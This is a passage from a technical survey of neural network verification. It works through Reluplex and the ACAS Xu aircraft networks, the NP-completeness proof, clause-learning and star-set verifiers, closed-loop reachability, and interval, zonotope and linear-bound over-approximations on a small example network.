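The four choices of d₁ and d₂ are the four activation patterns. A mixed-integer solver can also maximise z instead of searching for a value that violates a given bound. It would find a maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5, which proves z ≤ 0.6 and z ≤ 0.5 and disproves z ≤ 0.4.

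The encoding needs finite values for l and u. Sälzer and Lange (2022), who describe an equivalent version in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, note that suitable bounds are guaranteed to exist only if the specification bounds every input. Reluplex does not have this restriction, because a split needs only the sign of a ReLU's input.

Any sufficiently wide bounds give a correct encoding, but tight bounds make the problem easier to solve, because the solver usually starts by letting d take fractional values. MIPVerify, a verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, uses this kind of encoding and tries to find tight bounds before the main search. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always on or always off, the encoding needs no d for that ReLU.

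### The aircraft networks

The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's developers had used a lookup table that took more than 2 GB of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experimental replacement, they trained 45 networks that fit in less than 3 MB, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

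Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all. Its five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out errors in other encounters.

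Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy, satisfiable queries, with a four-hour limit for each query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

This comparison is a little unfair to mixed-integer programming. The encoding given to Gurobi used one very large constant instead of the individual bounds l and u, so the result doesn't show how well Gurobi would have done with tight bounds.

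The researchers then tested ten safety properties. The times below are totals over all the networks that gave an answer, converted from seconds.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 hours |
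| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all hold | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all hold | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | none |
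| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 hours |

So Reluplex settled 166 of 171 combinations of network and property and timed out on the other five.

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

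ACAS Xu has since become a standard benchmark in the annual verifier competition, where the leading tools now solve nearly all of its queries within minutes. It is still useful for checking that a new verifier works, but it reveals little about the limits of current ones.

### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues also argued that the verification problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial size that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the size and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For verification, "yes" means that a counterexample exists. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

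To show that the problem is hard, the proof translates 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. In the translation each variable is a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". For a clause with the values x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network computes

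y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. It can reach a total equal to the number of clauses only if the formula is satisfiable, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

Sälzer and Lange agree with the conclusion but found a flaw in each half of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the certificate, since running the network checks it quickly. But a counterexample consists of real numbers, and they gave no reason why these could always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Given the pattern, finding a matching counterexample is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. A standard result about linear programs also shows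 that if a counterexample exists, there is one with a short description.

The other flaw concerns the inputs. They can be any numbers between 0 and 1, but the translation works only if they are close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to force this by requiring that

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

lie between 0 and a small number ε. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5 both terms are 0, which is within the range. In fact every x from 0 to 1 passes. This ruins the translation, as one can see by setting every input to 0.5. Each clause then contains three values of 0.5, negated or not, and they add up to 1.5, so y = 1. Every formula would appear to be satisfiable.

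Sälzer and Lange's replacement requires that

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5 = 0

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 0.5, so the equation holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had fixed this flaw differently in a later journal version, but had not fixed the other flaw. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard for much simpler networks, such as those with one hidden layer and one output, or those whose weights and biases take only three values.

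The hardness result also applies to complete reachability methods, because they answer the same question. No reformulation can make complete verification fast in every case unless there is a fast algorithm for every NP-complete problem.

It doesn't follow that any particular network is hard to verify. NP-completeness concerns how the time grows over all possible networks and properties, including ones that somebody built to encode a difficult formula. A trained network with a given property is a single case, and may be an easy one. The hardness also depends on the number of ReLUs growing without limit. If there are never more than n of them, as Sälzer and Lange note, the problem takes only polynomial time, because 2^n linear programs are enough and 2^n is then a constant. (For 300 ReLUs this constant is about 10^90, so nobody should take much comfort from it.)

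The ACAS Xu results are better evidence that actual cases can be far easier than the worst case. For property 1, Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network on average. Solving time also varied greatly for a single network. Katz and colleagues tested whether the network's advisory stayed the same when each input value changed by at most δ. Around one input point, the proof took 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1 and only 6 seconds for δ = 0.01. The network had 300 ReLUs both times, but fewer of them tend to be unstable in a smaller region.

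### Learning from failed branches

If Reluplex had made eight nested splits and found a contradiction that depended only on the first five, it could undo the last three at once. SAT solvers go further and record the reason for a contradiction as a new constraint, which is called clause learning. In the example network, the first ReLU can't be off while the second is on. A solver that has recorded this constraint can switch the second ReLU off as soon as it switches the first off, so it never needs to try the combination again.

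Planet, which Ehlers developed independently of Reluplex in 2017, already used clause learning. It replaces the ReLU conditions with a linear over-approximation and uses learned clauses to cut branches from the search, according to *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023). The same paper describes the first version of Marabou as a faster Reluplex that still lacked clause learning.

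Marabou 2.0 followed in 2024. It can produce a proof of an UNSAT answer for a separate program to check. It also supports some smooth activation functions, but the completeness argument above does not extend to them. Work on the original algorithm continues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks and still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the technique's promise.

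NeuralSAT puts clause learning at the centre. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, describe how it works. Each ReLU has a true-or-false variable that indicates whether it is on. The solver repeatedly

- chooses a value for one of these variables,
- works out which other values follow from the learned clauses,
- uses linear programming and an over-approximation of the network to check whether a counterexample is still possible,
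- and, if none is, learns a clause from the failure and backtracks.

NeuralSAT remains complete despite its over-approximation. The solver uses it to discard branches that can't contain a counterexample, and when it is too loose to rule out a branch, the solver splits on another ReLU.

Duong and colleagues extended NeuralSAT into the verifier VeriStable, which also looks for ReLUs that have become stable in the current branch, explores several branches in parallel and sometimes restarts the search with the clauses it has learned. In their example, a network has four ReLUs and two outputs, and the property is that the first output always exceeds the second. The first lower bound on the difference is −0.1663, which is negative and so doesn't prove the property. Linear programming improves the bound to −0.0942 and shows that one ReLU is always on. VeriStable then splits on another ReLU. When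 that ReLU is off, the bound is 0.0001, which rules out a counterexample in that branch, so any counterexample must have the ReLU on. In the other branch, the bound is −0.0941 and the search continues.

Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. Their tests included a new benchmark they designed to be challenging, so the factor may well be smaller on other problems.

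Learned clauses can also be useful after a query ends. To find the largest safe change to an image, for instance, a user runs a binary search over values of ε, and an ordinary verifier starts from scratch for each value. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to keep its conflicts, which are combinations of on and off ReLUs that can't contain a counterexample. A conflict stays valid for a later query on the same network if the input set X is the same or smaller and the set of allowed outputs Y is the same or larger.

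A verifier can reuse what it learns from proving one bound when it proves a looser bound, but not always when it proves a tighter one. While proving z ≤ 0.6 on the example network, it may find that no counterexample has both ReLUs on. It can reuse this for z ≤ 0.7, but not for z ≤ 0.4, because x = 0.55 turns both ReLUs on and gives z = 0.45.

Elsaleh and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

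- **Largest safe change.** They used 1,000 MNIST images and a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- **Splitting the input region.** The queries came from a controller for docking spacecraft. When one timed out, Marabou halved the input region and tried again on each half. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92, and Marabou solved all 491 queries instead of 489.
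- **Explaining a classification.** The goal was a small set of pixels that suffices to fix the label of a traffic sign. The average size barely changed, from 848.5 to 844.2, although the sets shrank faster during much of the run.

The gains are modest. In the MNIST test, more than 800 of the 1,000 images remained unsolved with or without reuse, even though the network had fewer than twice as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network. The other two averages exclude cases where reuse could not help, namely 189 spacecraft queries that needed no input splitting and 930 of the 1,000 traffic signs.

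Conflicts are harder to reuse when the network itself changes, for instance after it is retrained to fix an error. Even a small adjustment to the weights may alter every constraint, so Yang and colleagues consider reusing clauses unsuitable here. Their solver, DeepInc, returns to the branches where the old search found a contradiction and checks whether the same contradiction still holds with the new weights. When the property held both before and after the change, this was sometimes several orders of magnitude faster than a fresh search. It was slower in some other cases, where a small change to the weights had substantially altered the network's behaviour.

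## Star sets in NNV and nnenum: complete verification by exact reachability

ExactReach is complete because it computes the reachable set without approximation. The verifiers NNV and nnenum build on the same idea but represent reachable sets with star sets, which take less computation to work with.

### Why the reachable set is a union of polytopes

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) introduced the method that Liu and colleagues call ExactReach. The method relies on the fact that if the inputs to a ReLU layer form a union of polytopes, so do the outputs.

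To see why, take a single polytope. Multiplying it by the weights and adding the biases may stretch, tilt or flatten it, but its sides stay flat. Now pick one on/off pattern for the layer's ReLUs. The points with that pattern are the ones where certain coordinates are positive and the rest are not, so they form a slice of the polytope with flat sides. On this slice the layer sets the "off" coordinates to zero and leaves the others alone, which gives another polytope. The layer's output is the union of these polytopes over all patterns. (The formula in the paper's main theorem leaves out the step that sets coordinates to zero, although the text before it includes the step.)

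The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the same argument applies to each layer in turn. The verifier then checks whether any of the final polytopes extends outside Y. If none does, the property holds. Otherwise it is violated, because every point in these polytopes is an output the network produces, so the verifier never returns "unknown".

Xiang and colleagues tried this on a network with random weights, three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven ReLUs each. For inputs between −1 and 1, the reachable set was a union of 1,250 polytopes. The worst case for a network of this size is 2^49, or about 560 trillion, but most of the slices were empty. The computation took 1,238 seconds, or 705 seconds on four processor cores. As a check, they ran the network on 8,000 evenly spaced inputs, and every output fell inside the computed set.

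ExactReach is inefficient in two ways. First, it goes through every on/off pattern of a layer, including the impossible ones. *SyReNN* (2021) points this out and presents an algorithm that considers only patterns the current polytope allows. Second, ExactReach has to keep converting its polytopes between two representations. One can store a polytope as a list of corners, which makes it easy to multiply by a matrix, or as a list of inequalities, which makes it easy to cut. A ReLU network requires both operations in every layer, and converting between the two lists takes a lot of computation.

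### Star sets

A star set avoids the conversion. It consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and linear inequalities on the coefficients α₁, …, α_m:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d }

The matrix C and the vector d list the inequalities. For example, the interval from −1 to 1 is a star with centre 0, one basis vector 1, and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Any bounded polytope can be written as a star.

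An affine layer x ↦ Wx + b changes the centre c to Wc + b and each basis vector v_i to Wv_i, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, part of the NNV documentation, describes this as a key advantage of the representation.

The ReLUs take more work. The algorithm goes through them one at a time and uses linear programs to find the smallest and largest values of that ReLU's input over each star.

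- If the input is never negative, the star stays the same.
- If it is never positive, the algorithm sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
- If it can have either sign, the algorithm cuts the star in two. One part gets the extra constraint that the input is at least zero. The other gets the constraint that it is at most zero, and its coordinate becomes zero.

Each ReLU's input is a linear function of the star set's coefficients, so splitting the set where that input is zero adds only one linear inequality to the constraints on the coefficients in each part. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) avoid solving many linear programs by first estimating the range of each ReLU's input from the coefficients' ranges alone.

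### The example network as three stars

For the example network, the input star is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The inputs to the two ReLUs are x and x − 0.5, which form a star with centre (0, −0.5) and basis vector (1, 1).

The first ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the algorithm cuts the star at α = 0. In the part with α ≤ 0, the second ReLU's input lies between −1.5 and −0.5. That ReLU is always off, and no further cut is necessary. In the part with α ≥ 0, its input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the algorithm cuts again at α = 0.5. The output layer then computes z = p − 2q for each of the three stars:

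| Coefficient | Star for (p, q) | Star for z | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 | centre (0, 0), vector (0, 0) | centre 0, vector 0 | 0 only |
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5 | centre (0, 0), vector (1, 0) | centre 0, vector 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 1 | centre (0, −0.5), vector (1, 1) | centre 1, vector −1 | 0 to 0.5 |

The union is [0, 0.5], which settles all three test queries at once.

### Termination and the number of stars

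The algorithm handles each ReLU once per star, replacing that star with at most two new ones. A network with n ReLUs therefore produces at most 2^n stars, and each requires finitely many linear programs. Unlike Reluplex, the algorithm has no repair loop, so it needs no limit on repairs. With exact arithmetic, the method is complete for ReLU networks when X and Y are polytopes. NNV's exact mode also covers one other piecewise linear activation function, but NNV can only over-approximate smooth ones such as the sigmoid.

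The number of stars can grow exponentially. Suppose we chain copies of the example network, doubling each copy's output before feeding it to the next. The first copy's doubled output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy receives every value between 0 and 1 twice and has to cut both stars at 0.5. After k copies there are 2^k + 1 stars from only 2k ReLUs, so 300 ReLUs would give about 10^45 stars. The algorithm keeps track of each star even though they overlap completely and the doubled output still covers only the interval from 0 to 1.

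Trained networks can produce far fewer pieces than the worst case. For property 3 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, NNV's exact output sets had between 88 and 70,631 pieces. *SyReNN* cites a theoretical result that the number of linear pieces in a randomly initialised network should grow only polynomially with the number of neurons.

Tran and colleagues compared NNV with other verifiers on properties 3 and 4 for all 45 aircraft networks, using four cores. The times are totals in seconds.

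| Verifier | Property 3 | Property 4 | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 | none |
| Marabou | 19,466 | 8,470 | none |
| NNV, exact stars | 1,371 | 470 | none |
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 | none |
| NNV, one enclosing star | 52 | 19 | 16 and 13 |

The four verifiers that left nothing unknown agree that each property holds for 42 networks and fails for three. (The paper's text swaps the meanings of "SAT" and "UNSAT", but the counts make the intended reading clear.) Katz and colleagues had tested 42 networks and found no violations, so the three failures must be in the networks they left out.

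Exact stars were over 20 times faster than Reluplex here. The interval-based ReluVal was faster than exact stars by a factor of 3 on property 3 and 17 on property 4. Computing the whole reachable set therefore beat the best-known constraint solvers on these networks, but it was not the quickest way to get a yes-or-no answer.

The algorithm's performance is mostly due to the star representation. The older polytope version timed out on most of the same networks, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which stars were more than 70 times faster than polytopes. According to the same review, a later method that stores each polytope together with all its faces, edges and corners outperformed exact stars on ACAS Xu.

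### Coarse sets first

A verifier that only has to settle one query can skip many of the cuts. nnenum, a tool for ReLU networks, combines star sets with coarser sets such as zonotopes. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), its developers say that these levels of abstraction make it faster without sacrificing completeness.

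The verifier tries a quick over-approximation before cutting a star. If the over-approximation fits inside Y, the verifier can discard that star. If not, it cuts the star and tries again on both parts. In the worst case it makes every cut and computes the exact set, so it remains complete.

Suppose the query is z ≤ 0.6 on the example network. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. These bounds prove only that z ≤ 0.75, so the verifier has to cut the star at x = 0. When x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0 and z is 0. When x ≥ 0, the first ReLU gives p = x, and the same bounds on the second ReLU give z ≤ 0.5. This proves the property with one cut instead of two. In a large network, discarding a star early may save thousands of later cuts.

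NNV moves from coarse to exact analysis in a different way. In the 2025 competition, it first ran the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it analysed the network with a loose over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact stars where possible, until it had a proof or ran out of time. NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth of seven tools. Ladner and colleagues report that the latest version of NNV, presented in *NNV3* (2026), extends the tool to graph neural networks, video and networks with uncertain weights.

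Each of these shortcuts serves a single query, so the verifier may have to start again for the next one.

### Finding every counterexample

The exact method can also return all counterexamples instead of just one. An output star uses the same coefficients α as the input, so any condition on the output translates into a condition on the input. Outputs violate the query z ≤ 0.4 when z > 0.4, which means α > 0.4 in the star where z = α and α < 0.6 in the star where z = 1 − α. Since x = α, the counterexamples are exactly the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6.

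A satisfiability method might return one counterexample, such as x = 0.5, and stop. That disproves the property, but it doesn't show whether the fault affects a tenth of the inputs or a single point. With the full set of counterexamples, an engineer can see how large the fault is and which inputs to use in retraining. Computing the full set takes longer because the verifier has to process every star that might contain a violation, instead of stopping at the first violation it finds.

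### Networks that control physical systems

An output set is also useful when a network's output affects its later inputs. A network that drives a car takes the car's speed and distance as input, outputs an acceleration, and then receives the speed and distance that result. Engineers call this a closed loop, and they call its physical part, here the car, the plant. To verify the loop, one computes the set of possible controls, works out which states the plant can reach, and feeds those states back into the network.

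Tran and colleagues did this for a network with five layers of 20 ReLUs that controls a car's speed. The lead car brakes suddenly, and the network, which acts every 0.1 seconds, must keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. They first used a discrete-time linear model of the cars. The system was safe if the lead car started at 27 metres per second or faster, and unsafe in the slower ranges they tested.

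Completeness carries over to a loop of this kind because each step of the plant is an affine map, and stars pass through affine maps exactly. Fifty steps therefore act like one large network with 50 × 100 = 5,000 ReLUs, and the exact algorithm still terminates in principle. Tran and Xiang describe a satisfiability method that is sound and complete for linear discrete-time systems too. But every step can cut every star again, so the number of stars rises quickly. NNV's faster mode replaces the stars at each step with one enclosing box, so it is not complete.

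Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term, proportional to the square of the speed, and modeled the cars' motion in continuous time. All the starting ranges they had tested became unsafe, even those that were safe under the linear model. They suspect that this is a general problem with training controllers in simulation, since a simulated plant never quite matches the real one.

The squared term also removes the guarantee of completeness. A ReLU is linear on each side of its kink, so one cut there removes all the error of a linear approximation. The curve v² bends everywhere, so a straight line between its ends over an interval of width w is up to w²/4 too high. Halving the interval reduces this error to a quarter, but no finite number of cuts reduces it to zero. As with any bounds that only converge, a property that holds with no margin may stay "unknown" forever.

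### How errors build up over time

Even small errors can become large when the output of each step is the input of the next. Suppose a system starts with x between 0 and 0.5 and moves at each step to x − z, where z is the output of the example network. In this range z = x, so the system goes straight to 0 and stays there. Now suppose a verifier computes the exact range of z but forgets that z depends on x. It subtracts one interval from the other:

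- After one step it has [0, 0.5] − [0, 0.5] = [−0.5, 0.5].
- After two steps it has [−0.5, 0.5] − [0, 0.5] = [−1, 0.5].

The lower end falls by another 0.5 at every step, although the true state is always 0. The analysis of the network was exact each time, and the whole error comes from treating x and z as unrelated. A star would avoid this error because x and z would both equal the same coefficient α, so their difference would be 0.

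Boxes cause a similar problem when the set of states rotates. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. If the verifier draws a new box after each such turn, the area grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, while the true set stays the same size.

The tools that researchers use for nonlinear systems all over-approximate, and their results vary accordingly. ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition for verifying physical systems, and one of its categories is for systems with neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. Three of the tools gave these results on some of the harder problems:

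| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | holds, 67 s | holds, 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | holds, 33 s | holds, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | unknown | no result listed | unknown |

An "unknown" result here often depends more on the tool and its settings than on the system. CROWN-Reach proved the pendulum property by dividing the starting region into 225 parts, and the quadrotor property by dividing that system's starting region into 1,024. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction.

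In the docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the reachable set that CORA computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety condition. Another benchmark, balancing a pole on a moving cart, is difficult because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds. The network therefore runs 500 times in 10 seconds, and each run can add to the error. CORA verified this benchmark only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% in each dimension.

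Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, try to reduce these errors with the CLIPPER algorithm. It joins all the time steps into one computation and bounds later states with linear functions of the starting state, to preserve the connection between them. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases. It can split on the sign of a ReLU's input, as verifiers for single networks do, but also on the state at an intermediate time. On two benchmarks with 96 cases each, splitting on intermediate states made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, and took 15% to 25% longer.

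CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 problem instances from the 2025 competition, and CORA, the next best, solved eight. The count is a little generous because four of the properties were false, and a tool got credit for those if it computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties, failing on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. Akinwande and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, so a system it certifies is safe in the model they use, but its reachability analysis can still return "inconclusive".

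Whether a property holds can depend on how the system is modeled. Akinwande and colleagues replace continuous motion with discrete steps, and the single-pendulum property is false in their version. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved it for continuous motion with a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool in the 2026 competition, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and it found a violation. These results may all be correct, because they apply to different systems.

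## Intervals, zonotopes and linear relaxations: incomplete verification by over-approximation

Exact reachability can produce too many stars to process, and it doesn't extend to curved activation functions. Many fast verifiers therefore compute a set that is larger than the reachable set but much simpler to describe. How much larger it is depends mainly on how well the verifier tracks the relationships between neurons' values.

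### What an enclosure can prove

An enclosure, or over-approximation, of the reachable set proves the property if it fits inside Y. To find one, a verifier starts from the inputs and computes, at each layer, a set that contains every value the layer can output. This makes the verifier sound, even if the sets also contain many values the layer can't output.

Verification by over-approximation is not complete, because an enclosure may extend outside Y even when the property holds. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call the resulting uncertainty the "unknown dilemma" in *UR4NNV*. An enclosure can disprove a property on its own only if it lies entirely outside Y, since every output then violates the property. Otherwise, the verifier needs a concrete counterexample, found by another method, to disprove it.

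A user therefore can't infer from an "unknown" result whether the network is safe. When NNV used one enclosing star on property 3 of the aircraft networks, it returned "unknown" for 16 networks. According to the exact verifiers, the property fails for three of these and holds for the other 13.

### Intervals

Interval propagation stores a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it takes the top of the range for each positive weight and the bottom for each negative one. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. For the example network z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with p and q again for the outputs of the two ReLUs:

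- x lies in [−1, 1], so p lies in [0, 1].
- x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so q lies in [0, 0.5].
- z = p − 2q lies between 0 − 2·0.5 = −1 and 1 − 2·0 = 1.

The upper bound of 1 is twice the true maximum. Reaching it would require p = 1 and q = 0 at the same time, but p is 1 only at x = 1, where q is 0.5. Intervals contain no information about which values occur together, so the verifier has to allow every combination.

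This error can grow quickly with depth. In the chain from the previous section, each copy of the example network passes its doubled output to the next. If a copy's input is at most u, interval analysis gives only the bounds p ≤ u and q ≥ 0, so the doubled output is at most 2u. After ten copies the upper bound is 1,024, while the true maximum is still 1. Computing this bound takes about as much work as running the network twice, but the bound is too loose to be useful. Exact stars give the true maximum but need 1,025 stars.

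### Zonotopes

In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. This established technique for analysing ordinary programs runs a program on whole sets of values at once. They used it to prove robustness for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

AI2 can use zonotopes as its sets. A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. If the same coefficient appears in the formulas for two neurons, both values change with it, a dependence that intervals can't express. Zonotopes also represent weighted sums of neurons exactly.

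A ReLU with both signs of input bends the set, and the result is no longer a zonotope. The verifier has to enclose it in a band between two parallel lines. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, give the band that DeepZ, a successor of AI2, uses for an input a between l and u:

λa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ λ(a − l),  with λ = u/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. A new coefficient gives the position between the two lines.

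In the example network, write x = ε₁. The first ReLU has λ = 0.5, and the second has λ = 0.5/2 = 0.25. Their bands are

p = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
q = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃

and so

z = p − 2q = 0.125 + 0.25ε₂ − 0.375ε₃.

The terms in ε₁ cancel because p and 2q rise with x at the same rate in this approximation. Since ε₂ and ε₃ can each take any value from −1 to 1, z lies between −0.5 and 0.75. This range is much tighter than the interval result, but still too loose to prove z ≤ 0.6. The zonotope treats the two approximation errors as independent, although both depend on x.

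### Linear bounds

A zonotope's parallel lines are wasteful. At x = −1 the lower line for p is at −0.5, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented the verifier DeepPoly in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019), and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) presented a closely related one, CROWN. Both let the lower line have a slope of its own:

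αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),  with α anywhere from 0 to 1

The lower bound is valid because αa is at most a when a is positive, and at most 0 when a is negative.

Instead of pushing a shape forward, these verifiers start from the output and substitute backwards. To bound z = p − 2q from above, they replace p by its upper bound, because it has a positive coefficient, and q by its lower bound, because it has a negative one:

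z ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.5 + α + |0.5 − 2α|. This gives:

| Slope α for the second ReLU | Upper bound on z |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 |

The upper bound is 1 − α when the slope α is below 0.25 and 3α when it is above, so the best slope is 0.25, which gives a bound of 0.75. The true maximum is 0.5, so z ≤ 0.6 holds, but none of these bounds proves it.

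In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. This gives a linear bound on the output that preserves its dependence on each input. The verifier finds each neuron's range, from l to u, by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

According to Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, DeepPoly and one version of CROWN set α to 0 if l is at least as far from zero as u, and to 1 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. For the second ReLU here, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the rule picks 0 and the bound is 1, which is no better than intervals and worse than a zonotope. The rule sets each slope from that neuron's bounds alone, but the best slope also depends on how later layers use the neuron. Still, the rule is a good default. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification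 of Neural Networks*, say that DeepPoly and CROWN can give better verification results than DeepZ. Later verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

Linear bounds also work for curved activation functions, as long as one can find a line above the curve and a line below it. CROWN covers tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well as ReLU. An incomplete verifier can therefore give sound proofs for networks to which the completeness arguments for Reluplex and exact stars don't apply.

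### The triangle relaxation

One needn't choose a single lower line. A linear program can use both extremes at once:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

Here h is the output of the ReLU. The three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

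For the example network, the linear program that maximises z returns x = 0.5, p = 0.75, q = 0 and z = 0.75. No choice of slopes could give a tighter bound than the slope 0.25 did, because every bound obtained this way follows from the triangles. The real network gives p = 0.5 at this input, so the solution is not a counterexample.

The same triangle is hidden in the mixed-integer encoding, whose last two inequalities are

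h ≤ u·d  and  h ≤ a − l(1 − d).

Suppose a solver lets d take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only the two ends. Since l is negative, the inequalities become

h/u ≤ d ≤ (a − l − h)/(−l).

A suitable d exists only if the left side is at most the right side. Multiplying out gives −l·h ≤ u(a − l − h), and collecting the terms in h gives

h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

the upper side of the triangle. Conversely, any point in the triangle allows some d between 0 and 1. The solution above has d = 0.75 for the first ReLU, as if it were three-quarters on.

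A verifier that encodes the network as constraints but never forces d to be 0 or 1 is a satisfiability method, and it is as incomplete as a zonotope. On the example network the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bounds on z | Answer to z ≤ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | unknown |
| Linear bounds, DeepPoly's slopes | −1 to 1 | unknown |
| Zonotope, DeepZ's band | −0.5 to 0.75 | unknown |
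| Linear bounds, best slopes | −0.5 to 0.75 | unknown |
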